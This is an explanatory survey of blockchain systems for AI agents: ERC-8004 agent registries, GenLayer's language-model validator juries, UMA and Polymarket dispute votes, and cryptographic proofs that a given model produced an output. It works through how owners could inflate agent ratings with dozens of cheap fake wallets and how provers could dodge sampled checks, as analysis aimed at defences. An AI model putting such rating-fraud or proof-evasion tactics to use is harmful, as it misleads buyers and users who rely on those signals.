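*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes an Ethereum standard that defines three registries anyone can use. The standard does not assign tasks or pay rewards. Its contracts went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026.

| Registry | What it stores | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A transferable token for each agent, its owner and a link to a registration file | Hosting the file, and checking that the services it lists work |
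| Reputation | A number, optional tags for what it measures, and whether the reviewer has withdrawn it | Storing evidence, deciding which reviewers to trust and detecting fake ones |
| Validation | A request for an independent check of some work, and the validator's verdict | Choosing how to check, and rewarding or punishing validators |

The validation registry is for work where mistakes have serious consequences. A validator might repeat the job with its own money at stake, or check a cryptographic proof. But *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no validation registry in use on the three main networks it studied up to 13 May 2026.

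The rules for rating agents under Ethereum's *ERC-8004* have changed. In the first draft, the blockchain recorded only that an agent had allowed a client to rate it, and the rating itself was stored elsewhere. A later version put a score from 0 to 100 on the chain but still required the agent's signed permission. The contracts now in use require no permission and accept almost any number. An agent can no longer block ratings from unhappy customers, but people who have never used it can also rate it. The contracts reject only ratings from the agent's registered owner and operators.

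Ratings are attached to an agent's registry entry, which the owner can sell or point to different software. A buyer could acquire an entry with good ratings and run a worse model under it. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends that an identity also cover the operator, the model or software version and the tasks the agent may perform.

### The case for a history that no platform controls

Suppose the freight company's agent has worked through one private marketplace for three years. If the marketplace closes or bans the company, the agent loses its record. The marketplace could also quietly delete bad ratings of a seller it favours. With a public registry, a retailer that has never used that marketplace can still find the agent, read its ratings and count only those from reviewers it trusts. Other smart contracts can also read the ratings. If a reviewer withdraws a rating, the registry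 marks it as withdrawn but doesn't delete it.

Older tools, such as the certificates that identify websites, authenticate a domain but provide no information about its owner's conduct, as Xiong and colleagues point out. A public registry also lets outsiders measure abuse. Xiong and colleagues could collect every registration and rating on three chains, whereas studying a private marketplace would have required its operator to share the data.

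Registry records are only partly permanent, because much of the information sits in ordinary files that the registry links to. Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, found readable registration files for only 72 of the first 10,000 agents, and two of those files had disappeared by the time Liu came to archive them.

### What the registries contained in 2026

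The registries grew quickly. Xiong and colleagues counted 173,473 registered agents by mid-May, though few of these entries described an agent that anyone could hire. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) puts the number of identities in blockchain-based agent markets at more than 550,000 by October.

| Measure, to 13 May 2026 | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
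| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as possibly coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The second row covers the services the files declare, whether or not they work. Ownership was also concentrated. Liu found that 394 wallets held the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum, which were all registered within eight hours. Some of this concentration is harmless. Xiong and colleagues found that the platform Nookplot had registered 6,975 agents and passed nearly all of them on to separate addresses.

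Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybil attacks, in which someone creates many identities to gain influence. They traced where each reviewer's wallet got its first money and grouped wallets with a common source. A common source is circumstantial evidence, because a platform that sets up wallets for its users would leave the same trace. Some reviewers may be monitoring software. Liu found that a single address submitted 645 of the 980 early ratings on Ethereum, almost all of them tagged as checks of whether agents were online or trustworthy.

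Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Whatever the motive for them, so many linked reviewers can't count as independent customers.

Even honest ratings can be impossible to combine. Under the tag "review", some reviewers used a scale of 0 to 5 and others a scale of 0 to 100. Others entered an agent's revenue in the field used for ratings.

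### Sixty fake customers

Suppose 20 real customers have each given a packing-list agent 60 out of 100, and buyers hire only agents with an average of at least 90. The owner opens new wallets and gives the agent 100 from each. Xiong and colleagues give the number of top ratings needed:

k = n · (τ − m) / (v − τ), rounded up

Here n is the number of existing ratings, m their average, τ the target and v the highest rating allowed. The owner needs 20 · 30 / 10 = 60 fake ratings. These cost about 16 cents on Base, at the median fee of $0.0027 per rating, and $3.30 on Ethereum. Since the contract doesn't cap ratings at 100, a single rating of 690 would also reach the target.

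Most real agents have so few ratings that the attack is even easier. On all three chains, one top rating was enough to lift the median agent to 90. There had been little to steal so far, as Xiong and colleagues could trace only $0.70 in payments to the median agent on Base. They did not investigate whether anyone had lost money through a fake rating.

They recommend replacing the average with a median or a trimmed mean, which would make the rating of 690 harmless. But when the fake ratings come from many identities, the median does worse than the average in this example. With 21 fake ratings against 20 honest ones, the median jumps to 100.

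Requiring a deposit makes fake ratings more expensive. Suppose every reviewer must put down $5 and loses it if someone shows that the rating is fake. An owner who posts 60 fake ratings then has to tie up $300. If one fake in ten is caught, the expected loss is $30, which is still cheap if the ratings win a contract worth thousands. The owner gets everything back if nobody checks, so the deposit works only if somebody investigates ratings and somebody else settles disputes. Honest customers must also put down $5, about seven times what the median agent on Base had received.

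An identity check limits the number of fakes instead. If each verified company may rate an agent once, and the owner controls three such companies, the average rises only from 60 to about 65. But whoever verifies the companies can make mistakes or turn applicants away, so the registry again depends on a gatekeeper. As a compromise, Xiong and colleagues suggest that wallets funded from the same source share one capped vote. If the owner's 60 wallets counted as one reviewer, the average would reach only 62, but the owner could get around this by funding each one from a different source.

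Requiring proof of payment would exclude nearly all the ratings now in the registry, but it would not stop this owner, who can pay the agent from each fake wallet and get the money back, minus fees.

These measures also don't prevent a real customer from giving a mistaken rating. The retailer may rate the agent 100 as soon as the agent returns a tidy list, days before anyone opens the container and finds 40 lamps instead of 400. The retailer can then withdraw the rating, but another buyer may already have relied on it.

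### Limiting the loss instead of the fakes

Zhang and colleagues accept that fake identities will exist and try to limit how much money they can take. In AgentValve, each agent sets limits on how much it will risk on particular other agents. A payment goes through only if a chain of these limits connects the buyer to the seller and has enough room for the amount. The contract reserves that room when it makes the payment. A good or neutral rating frees it, and a bad rating uses it up permanently.

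If honest agents have extended two limits of $10 each to agents controlled by an attacker, they can have at most $20 at risk. This holds even if the attacker creates 10,000 identities that trust one another with $1,000 each, because every payment to the attacker has to pass through one of those two limits. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, the amount at risk stayed within the bound, and approving a common payment cost between $0.04 and $0.21.

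Somebody still has to choose the agents that extend the first limits. Zhang and colleagues call these agents TrustRoots and assume they are honest. The bound also doesn't depend on why a job went wrong. If an honest agent misreads the packing list, a bad rating from the retailer reduces what the retailer can lose through the same limits next time, but the seller already has the money.

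## Contracts that ask language models to judge facts: GenLayer and the oracle problem

The retailer could have a smart contract hold the payment until the contract receives confirmation that 400 lamps have arrived, instead of paying the seller first and rating it afterwards. Somebody or something has to supply that confirmation. GenLayer, a blockchain project, has a group of language models do this and settles their disagreements by a vote.

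### The oracle problem

The computers that maintain a blockchain can check signatures and rerun calculations, but they can't check facts about the outside world. A contract that depends on such facts is only as reliable as the oracle that supplies them, which is known as the oracle problem. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) reports that 41 attacks on oracles in 2022 caused more than $400 million in losses.

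Chainlink, the largest oracle service, combines price reports from many operators so that one false report has little effect. But no data feed exists for a question such as whether goods arrived "in reasonable condition". A language model can answer such a question by reading the damage report and the contract.

A language model's answer to a factual question is a claim about the outside world, which the chain can't check. Rerunning the model shows at most that it gives the same answer again. A cryptographic proof would confirm which model produced the answer, but not that the answer is true. The model therefore serves as the oracle, and the oracle problem remains unsolved. GenLayer advertises contracts with "No oracles, no intermediaries" because its validators fetch web pages themselves, but the contract then depends on whoever publishes those pages.

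### How a GenLayer contract reaches a verdict

GenLayer's "Intelligent Contracts" are Python programs that can fetch web pages and send plain-English prompts to a language model. They run on computers called validators. Each validator's operator puts down a deposit and chooses which model to run.

GenLayer's *The Equivalence Principle* gives the example of a contract that records the result of a sports match. It works as follows:

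1. The network selects a small group of validators, typically five, and makes one of them the leader.
2. The leader fetches the web page named in the contract and prompts its model for the score, the winner and an explanation.
3. The other validators do the same with their own models. Each compares its result with the leader's and submits an encrypted vote, so that nobody can copy anyone else's.
4. The validators reveal their votes. If a majority accepts the leader's result, the contract stores it. If a majority rejects it, another validator becomes leader and tries again.

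If the group still can't agree, the transaction ends as "undetermined" and changes nothing in the contract.

Two models rarely produce the same words, so the contract's author has to define which differences matter. In the match example, the score and the winner must be identical, but the validators ignore the explanation. The contract still stores the explanation, and a later reader might mistake it for the group's reasoning, although only the leader's model wrote it.

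Other kinds of answer need different rules. For a price, the contract's author might allow a difference of 2%, since the price can move between readings. For a quality score from 0 to 10, a difference of one point might be acceptable, unless one of the scores is 0, which means rejection. For longer texts, each validator can prompt its model to decide whether two answers are equivalent. Operators may customise this prompt, so two validators can apply different standards to the same pair of answers. For a summary, a validator can judge the leader's version against the source instead of writing its own.

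GenLayer warns contract authors not to write a rule that checks only the format of the leader's answer. Under such a rule, a single dishonest leader could set any result, because the other voters would accept any correctly formatted answer.

Even a careful rule tests only whether the validators agree. If their models all misread the packing list in the same way, as the honest agents did in the earlier freight vote, the contract pays for 360 lamps that don't exist.

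### Appeals, stakes and penalties

An accepted result becomes final only after a waiting period, during which anyone can appeal by posting a bond. According to GenLayer's *Appeals Process*, new validators then join the original ones and decide whether to reopen the case. If they do, a new leader produces a new result and the whole group votes on it. Each further appeal doubles the number of validators, until a majority agrees or every validator has taken part. A successful appellant receives a reward, and an unsuccessful one may lose the bond.

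In an interview reproduced in Boorghani's *AI-Powered Court System Is Coming to Crypto With GenLayer*, GenLayer said that an average transaction takes about 100 seconds and the waiting period lasts 30 minutes. Appeals lengthen both. GenLayer describes the result as "permanent and irreversible" once the waiting period ends, so a retailer who opens the container three days later is too late to appeal.

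To join, a validator must deposit at least 42,000 of GenLayer's tokens, called GEN. The network then draws validators at random, with chances that depend on this formula from GenLayer:

weight = (0.6 · own stake + 0.4 · stake lent by others)^0.5

Because of the square root, doubling a stake raises the weight by only about 41%. GenLayer presents this as a way to stop large holders from dominating. However, the formula applies to each validator, not each owner. Splitting 168,000 GEN among four validators gives an owner twice the total weight of putting it all into one. The rule therefore favours large holders who are willing to run several validators, unless the network can detect that the validators have the same owner.

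GenLayer's accounts of its penalties differ. An earlier GenLayer article says that validators who "voted incorrectly" lose part of their deposit. The project's page on penalties lists only missed deadlines as grounds for a penalty, while its page on staking, last updated in June 2026, also lists supporting fraudulent transactions.

The difference matters because the network has no access to the correct answer. It can identify an incorrect vote only as one that the final majority disagreed with. Suppose a validator gains r for voting with the majority and loses F for voting against it, and it puts the chance that the majority will say yes at q. Its expected payoffs are:

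- for voting yes: q · r − (1 − q) · F
- for voting no: (1 − q) · r − q · F

Voting yes pays better whenever q is above one half. The validator's own view of the evidence matters only to the extent that it helps predict the other votes. A validator whose model correctly reads the blurred packing list as 40 should still vote for 400 if it expects most models to misread it that way. Such a penalty would also encourage operators to run the most popular model, making validators' errors more alike.

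GenLayer was still working on these questions in 2026. Its roadmap from early that year describes three test networks. GenLayer planned to use the second, Bradbury, to find out which models suit which contracts and how to treat "honest, lazy and malicious validators". Stakely's *GenLayer launches Bradbury, its new testnet for testing AI within blockchain consensus* (2026) announced the start of that network on 26 March. The third, Clarke, and a final round of security audits were to follow before the main network opened. Some projects were already using GenLayer Studio in production, but the roadmap describes Studio as a centralised simulation of the network, so their contracts ran without independent validators.

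### When a larger jury makes the error more likely

GenLayer bases its appeals on a theorem about juries, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If n jurors vote independently on a yes-or-no question, and each is right with probability p, then the chance that the majority is right is

P = the sum, over every k greater than n/2, of C(n,k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n−k)

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k jurors out of n. If p is above one half, P rises towards 1 as the jury grows. If p is below one half, P falls towards 0. GenLayer's documentation says simply that independent reasoners in a group are more likely to be right than any individual. The company's pitch deck, which Boorghani quotes, includes the condition that each participant be "more likely than not to make a correct decision".

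| Chance that one validator is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 11 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% on every question | 94% | 99% |
| 30% on every question | 16% | 8% |
| 90% on five questions in six, 30% on the sixth | 85.3% | 84.6% |

In the last row, as in the first, a validator is right 80% of the time on average. But the larger jury does slightly worse than the smaller one, because it loses more accuracy on the hard questions than it gains on the easy ones. An average accuracy above one half is therefore not enough to show that larger juries help.

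Appeals make this worse if people mostly appeal the hard questions. Suppose each validator has a 30% chance of judging a question correctly, and four of six new validators must agree to reopen the case. An appeal then has about a 7% chance of reopening the case if the first verdict was wrong, and about a 74% chance if it was right. Someone who appeals a wrong verdict may also lose the bond.

Every validator's accuracy can fall below one half even on a question that isn't obscure, for example when a web page is misleading or when most models read a contract term differently from the people who signed the contract. The calculation also assumes that validators' errors are independent, which is unlikely if they run similar models on the same page.

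### Token holders as the jury: UMA and Polymarket

People already vote on facts this way. On a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so somebody has to rule on whether it happened. Polymarket, which handled more than $33 billion of trades in 2025, leaves many of these rulings to an oracle called UMA.

In UMA, someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, and the outcome is accepted unless someone challenges it within a set period, from two hours to two days. Kota reports that challengers dispute only about 1.5% of proposals. A dispute can lead to a vote among holders of the UMA token. The vote is weighted by how many tokens each holder has staked and takes two to four days.

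Many of these disputes concern timing. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026) examined 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026. In 53.9% of them, voters decided that the proposal came too early to settle the question. Another 24.8% ended in "yes" and 19.3% in "no".

UMA fines voters who end up in the minority, according to DL News, so the payoffs above apply to them too. *SoK: Market Microstructure for Decentralized Prediction Markets* (2025) compares the arrangement to a beauty contest in which judges win by picking the contestant they expect the other judges to pick. It usually works because the truth is the obvious answer for voters to settle on, but it can fail when they expect large holders to back something else. Although UMA keeps ballots secret until voting ends, Bloomberg's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025) describes voters arguing over outcomes in an online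 chatroom, where they can learn how others intend to vote.

In March 2025, traders on Polymarket had bet about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to Donald Trump's proposed minerals deal before April. Nobody had signed a deal, but the market resolved to "yes". ForkLog, citing the journalist Colin Wu, reported that one holder had cast 5 million tokens, 25% of the votes, through three accounts. Cryptonewz (2025) reported that Polymarket conceded the market had resolved too soon but denied that this was a "market failure" that called for refunds. UMA's supporters replied that the oracle had worked as intended and had not been attacked.

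A quarter of the votes can't decide the outcome alone. By October 2025 an answer needed 65% to pass, and if the same threshold applied in March, other voters with at least 40% of the votes must also have chosen "yes". They may have misjudged the question, or they may have expected to be fined for voting against a large holder. The published totals don't show why they voted that way.

The largest dispute of that summer was about clothing. The market asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would appear in a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, which some traders considered a suit and others did not. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* gives the results of three votes:

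| Date of dispute | Winning answer | Share for the winner | Share for "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 June | No suit yet | 92.74% | 7.26% |
| 30 June | No suit yet | 93.76% | 6.00% |
| 4 July | No suit | 93.25% | 5.44% |

The market closed at "no" on 8 July, after $242 million of trading. The three votes weren't independent evidence, so agreement of more than 90% is less decisive than it looks. By the second vote, everyone knew how the first had gone, so the majority was easy to predict.

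The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that all UMA tokens together were worth only $95 million at the time. UMA's security depends on a corrupt vote costing more than it could earn. Trading volume overstates those potential earnings, since it counts the same contract every time it changes hands, but comparing it with the tokens' value shows why traders worried. Ownership was also concentrated. In October 2025 the five largest wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes, and the 13 largest had enough to pass any answer.

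That December, UMA's voters had to rule on a bet about Polymarket itself. Traders had bet more than $59 million on whether the company would launch its US platform before the end of the year. In November, it had quietly opened the platform to a small group of testers. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) reports that traders disagreed about whether this counted as a launch. A better source of facts could not have settled the dispute, because both sides knew what had happened.

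### How accurately language models settle markets

Language models are much quicker and cheaper than a vote of token holders. Chainlink Labs tested a resolver built on one model with 1,660 settled Polymarket questions. Kota reports that it got 89.3% right overall, 99.7% on sports and 84.3% on politics. The conditions were favourable because each market had more than $100,000 of trading, so the press had probably covered the event well, and because Chainlink Labs did not exclude questions whose answers might have been in the model's training data.

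UMA's deployed bot, OOTruthBot, answers questions for about half a cent each. Kota gives its accuracy as about 90% in one passage and 78% in another. The bot can answer "too early", which is useful because the token holders often reach that verdict.

Kota's experiment tests the assumption that jurors err independently. Three models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, answered 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a US exchange whose staff settle its markets. Each model received the same packet of up to ten web sources. Individually, the models got between 81.2% and 82.4% right. A majority vote got 82.9% right, compared with the roughly 91% expected if their errors had been independent.

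All three models were wrong together on 114 questions. Independent models with the same accuracy would all have been wrong on about seven. These 114 cases were more than half of the majority vote's 203 errors, so most of its errors were unanimous and could not be detected from the vote count.

Some of these errors came from gaps in the sources. All three models answered no when asked whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of a television show's new season. He did, but none of the ten sources mentioned it. Other errors came from the models interpreting the sources in the same way. They were asked whether a US budget bill that became law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the health programme for people with low incomes. All three noticed that the sources implied cuts of about $825 billion, but still answered no because no source stated that the bill had become law.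 Larger juries of similar models would probably repeat both mistakes.

Agreement was still informative when the models were also confident. On the 563 questions where they agreed and their average confidence was high, they were right 97.9% of the time. When they split two to one, the majority was right only 57.8% of the time. Kota suggests automatically settling questions where the models agree with high confidence and sending the rest, about half, to people. The threshold for high confidence came from the same 1,189 questions, so the 97.9% figure needs testing on new ones.

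Kota also let the models read each other's reasoning and revise their answers. Accuracy was only 76.1%, which Kota attributes to confident models talking others out of correct answers. But the published counts show just 88 revised answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, far too few to explain a fall of almost seven points. Most of the gap must have existed before any model read another's reasoning, although the first round was supposed to work the same way in both tests. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against debate.

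*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested models only on disputed questions. Five models with web access judged 259 Polymarket markets, using only information from before UMA's decision. They agreed with UMA's final ruling between 71.4% and 89.6% of the time. These figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, so a model that endorsed a mistaken ruling would be counted as right. The models' searches could also have turned up public arguments about how the vote was likely to go.

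In a second test, the models read the rules of 1,098 markets, half of which had ended in a dispute, and predicted which ones had. The best model scored 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. Contract drafters therefore can't rely on these models to flag wording that will later lead to a dispute.

Stronger models would probably score higher on all these tests, but a set of sources that leaves out the crucial fact would mislead them just as much.

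Similar votes govern decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members use tokens to decide on spending and rules. Wen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Agostino Capponi and colleagues in which agents with web access evaluated DAO proposals and tended to agree with the members' collective vote. This too measures agreement with the voters, and is little evidence of whether the decisions were good. GenLayer intends to give AI a standing role in governance, and sets aside 5% of its network's rewards for a future organisation called the DeepThought AI-DAO.

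### Arbitration without proof of truth

Defenders of these systems can reply that proof of truth is the wrong standard. A representative of the GenLayer Foundation told DL Research that real contracts often contain terms such as "good faith" and "reasonable timeframe", which ordinary smart contracts can't interpret. There may be no fact that settles what such a term means in a particular case, but the parties still need a decision, and they can agree in advance on how to get one.

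Commercial arbitration works much the same way. Two companies agree to accept an arbitrator's ruling before they know what they will disagree about, and the ruling normally binds them even if it is mistaken. They accept some risk of error in return for a quick, final answer. If the lamps are worth $800, a lawsuit could cost more than the shipment, and both companies might prefer a verdict within the hour that is right nine times out of ten. Agents that make thousands of small deals would have even more reason to accept that tradeoff. In July 2026, Pulzo's *Nace Internet Court* (2026) reported the launch of a standard for arbitrating disputes between AI agents.

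This is a good argument for the suit market, where the traders disagreed about what a word meant and any fair procedure would have disappointed some of them. It is a poor defence of the minerals market, because anyone could look up whether Ukraine had agreed to a deal, and the traders had accepted a procedure for finding out.

Arbitration also has protections that these systems lack. The parties know who the arbitrator is, arbitrators are expected to disclose any stake in the outcome, and a court can set aside a ruling obtained by fraud. UMA's voters are anonymous and can bet on the markets they judge. Critics told DL News that large holders could secretly work with bettors, though UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, said he had seen no evidence of it. VentureBeat's *GenLayer launches a new method to incentivize people to market your brand* describes GenLayer's ambition to become a "synthetic,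 global jurisdiction". In a jurisdiction whose final rulings are irreversible, a defrauded party would have to seek compensation elsewhere.

Agreeing to a procedure in advance is also fair only if both sides know roughly how often it fails. In Kota's test, the best method was right on 93% of sports questions but only 58% of questions about companies, so two firms that put a company question to such a jury would be accepting odds close to a coin toss.

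The freight company and the retailer could reduce their risk when they draft the contract. They could name the warehouse's count as the evidence instead of the packing list, let the models answer "undetermined", and delay the payment until the retailer has had a week to open the container.

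## Proving on a blockchain that a given model produced an output

A jury of language models is vulnerable to dishonest operators as well as shared errors. The operator of a GenLayer validator chooses its model, but the other validators see only the answers, so the operator could run a cheaper model or type in an answer by hand. Anyone who pays for a named model through a web service has the same problem. Researchers have developed several ways to show that a particular model produced a particular output, and by November 2026 they could do so for a model with 400 billion parameters.

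### What the provider has to show

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the claim as

y = F(W, x, r)

The model's reply is y = F(W, x, r), where W is the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), x is the prompt, r is a random seed, and F is the exact procedure for computing a reply. Before any prompts arrive, the provider publishes a commitment to W, a short digest that fixes every weight. A checker then accepts y only with evidence that the committed weights produced it.

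The formula includes a seed, r, because models usually generate text partly at random. A provider that can pick r can run the model repeatedly and keep the reply it likes best. Suppose a model misreads the packing list as 400 lamps in one run out of ten. In 20 runs, the freight company has an 88% chance of getting at least one reply of 400, and that reply would come with a valid proof. Solberg therefore requires a seed that the provider did not choose.

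A smart contract can't test the claim by running F. Every computer that maintains the chain repeats a contract's calculations, and a model with 32 billion parameters needs roughly 64 billion additions and multiplications for each token (a word or part of a word). Each computer would also have to store about 32 gigabytes of weights, at one byte per parameter. *AZR*, a study of AI verification on blockchains, notes that neither a user nor a contract can re-execute such a model to check an answer. The provider has to run the model off the chain and give the contract something that takes less computation to check.

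### How a zero-knowledge proof of inference works

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it, here the model's weights. The provider, called the prover, first converts the model to use only integers, because the proof needs exact equations and normal models round their results at every step. It then commits to the integer weights, runs the converted model on the prompt and records every intermediate value.

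Each layer of the model then becomes a set of equations that these values must satisfy. Most of the computation is matrix multiplication, and checking a product takes much less work than computing one. To check that Y = WX for matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, a checker can pick a random vector v and compare Yv with W(Xv). That takes about 75 million multiplications instead of 125 billion, and a wrong Y almost never passes. But the checker needs W, which the provider may want to keep secret.

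A method called sumcheck avoids this problem. Every entry of a matrix product is a sum, and sumcheck lets the checker test a sum without receiving all its terms. For example, a prover might commit to the list 3, 1, 4, 2 and claim that it adds up to 10.

1. The prover sends the totals of the two halves, 4 and 6. The checker confirms that they add up to 10 and picks a random number, say 5.
2. The prover folds the halves together by replacing each matching pair a, b with a + 5(b − a). The list is now 8, 6. The checker, who hasn't seen the list, can work out that its total must be 4 + 5(6 − 4) = 14.
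3. The prover sends 8 and 6. The checker confirms that they add up to 14, picks another random number, say 3, and folds them into 8 + 3(6 − 8) = 2.
4. The prover uses its commitment to show that the original list, folded with 5 and then 3, does give 2.

Now suppose the prover claims a total of 11, with halves of 5 and 6. After the first fold, the checker expects 5 + 5(6 − 5) = 10, but the true folded list adds up to 14. The prover has to lie again in every round until the commitment exposes the lie. It would escape only if, in some round, the checker happened to pick a number that made the false and true totals equal. In the first round, that number is 1. Each round of this example has at most one such number, while Solberg's system draws from about 2^124 possibilities, and even a list of a million numbers needs only 20 rounds.

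Some steps don't reduce to a few additions and multiplications. One is softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions by replacing each score s with e^s and dividing by the total. For the exponentials, the designers publish a table of inputs and outputs, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table. A method called LogUp encodes each pair as one number and checks, for a random α, that

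Σ 1/(α − a(i)) = Σ m(j)/(α − t(j))

The a(i) are the pairs the prover used, the t(j) are the rows of the table, and m(j) is the number of times the prover used row j. A pair that isn't in the table adds a term on the left with no match on the right, so the two sides differ for almost every α. Solberg's table has 67 million rows, and a proof for 4,096 tokens looks up about 108 billion values.

To save time, Solberg's system counts only up to 2,130,706,432 and then returns to zero, so some false equations look true and could be used to cheat. The designer has to prove that every quantity stays small enough that this never happens.

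In practice, the prover computes the random numbers itself by hashing everything it has sent so far. Nobody else has to supply them, so anyone can check the finished proof later.

### The largest models with proofs

In 2024, zkLLM proved a pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. *DiFR* (2025) reports that committing to the model took 986 seconds and the proof took 803 seconds, and extrapolates to 23 days of committing and 18 days of proving for a 2,000-token reply. These estimates are too high, because a provider can commit to the weights once and reuse the commitment, and one proof can cover all the tokens of a finished reply. For a model with 7 billion parameters, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM at 388 seconds, with a 183-kilobyte proof that took 2.4 seconds to check.

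By late 2026, provers could handle much larger models:

| | Sable | Seal, Then Sample | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama-2-70B | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters |
| What the prover covered | One sequence of 4,096 tokens | 5 of 163 parts of one run | 24 requests of 1,024 tokens |
| Hardware | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | CPU machine with 2 TB of memory | One H100 GPU, 24 CPU cores |
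| Proving time | 92.5 seconds | 1,259 seconds | 221 to 226 seconds |
| Proof size | 134.8 MiB | 4.34 MiB | 18.78 MB per request |
| Time to check | 19 seconds on one CPU core | 46 seconds | 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads |

Anthropic developed FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only earlier proof of the same model, Maverick, took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. At that rate, FlashProve's batch of 24 requests would have taken about two weeks instead of less than four minutes. Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for any one token, roughly half as many as Qwen2.5-32B, so the task is easier than the model's size suggests. The speed also depends on batching. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, gives about 111 tokens per second for a batch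 of 24 but only 17 for a single request.

Proving an output still takes much more computation than producing it. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that proving takes 72 to 94 times the GPU time of running the model normally. Committing to the weights takes another 39 minutes, but one commitment covers about 16 million requests. Solberg's system takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a reply as its integer model takes to produce it, and a proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents at rental prices.

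The proofs may also cover only part of how a model produced a reply. By default, FlashProve checks only one token, the model's top choice after a given text, according to Solberg, whose system competes with it. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. Neither setting checks random sampling, and FlashProve accepts a reply that the provider has cut short. Solberg's proofs cover every token, the sampling and the point where the reply stops. However, they aren't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights.

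Both systems prove the integer version of the model, so a customer who wants the guarantee has to accept a slightly different model. Solberg's version picks the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text, and FlashProve's does so at more than 90%. Scores on standard tests differ less than these figures might suggest. Solberg's integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within two percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

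### Proving only part of the run

A prover can save time by proving only a random sample of the calculation. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, split a run of Llama-2-70B into 163 parts and committed to the values passed between them. They then proved the two parts that handle the prompt and the reply, plus a random three of the other 161. A single false part among those 161 had a 1.9% chance of being sampled. If a provider kept using the same false part, auditors would need 37 separate samples to have an even chance of catching it.

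The prover also mustn't control the sample. If the sample depends only on the prover's own commitments, the prover can keep changing them until the sample misses the false part. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2, a much smaller model. Lim and Yong therefore want a service to record one commitment per request before anyone knows the random numbers. A blockchain would suit this well because it fixes the order of entries and later blocks can supply the randomness. A customer who only needs to convince themselves could instead wait for the commitment and then send the provider a random number.

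*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids the integer version by sampling. The provider runs the normal model, and the proof checks sampled blocks of the calculation within a tolerance for rounding. By default, the provider can skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every reply and still pass. Song chose these limits to catch a provider that saves money by using a cheaper model, because the switch usually makes most of the calculation wrong. The limits wouldn't protect the retailer, because changing "40" to "400" might take only one token.

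### Getting a proof onto the chain

An auditor with a laptop can wait 17 or 19 seconds to verify a proof, but that is far too long for a smart contract. The contract would also have to receive the proof, and FlashProve's proof is about 100 times as large as the one measured for zkLLM.

Solberg plans to shrink the proof through recursion. The prover makes a second proof that a checker would accept the first, and repeats this until the result is small enough. Solberg estimates that the first repetition would add about 10% to the proving time, but has implemented only part of the recursion. *NanoZK* (2026) produces about 7 kilobytes of proof per layer, but tested only layers much narrower than those of large models.

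Until recursion works at this scale, an oracle (a person or service) has to check the large proofs off the chain and report the result to the contract, although anyone with the proof can detect a false report.

### Optimistic verification

In optimistic verification, the contract accepts a result without proof and examines it only if somebody objects. Conway, So and colleagues (2024), in *opML*, took the idea from optimistic rollups, which handle transactions the same way. For the freight payment, it would work as follows:

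1. The provider runs the model on the packing list and posts the result with a deposit.
2. A challenge period begins. *Fortytwo* (2025) gives its typical length as seven days.
3. Anyone can rerun the model. A checker who gets a different result posts a deposit of their own and opens a dispute.
4. The contract narrows the dispute to a single step, executes that step and takes the loser's deposit.
5. If nobody objects in time, the contract treats the result as correct and pays.

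The contract finds the disputed step by bisection. Suppose the calculation has a billion steps, and the two sides agree on the starting point but not on the result. Each side posts a hash of its intermediate values after step 500 million. If the hashes match, the disagreement started in the second half, and otherwise in the first. The next round splits that half. Since 2^30 is about 1.07 billion, 30 rounds are enough to isolate one step, and 40 would be enough for a calculation of a trillion steps. The two sides then submit the isolated step's inputs, with Merkle proofs that these match the hashes they posted, and the contract carries out the step itself.

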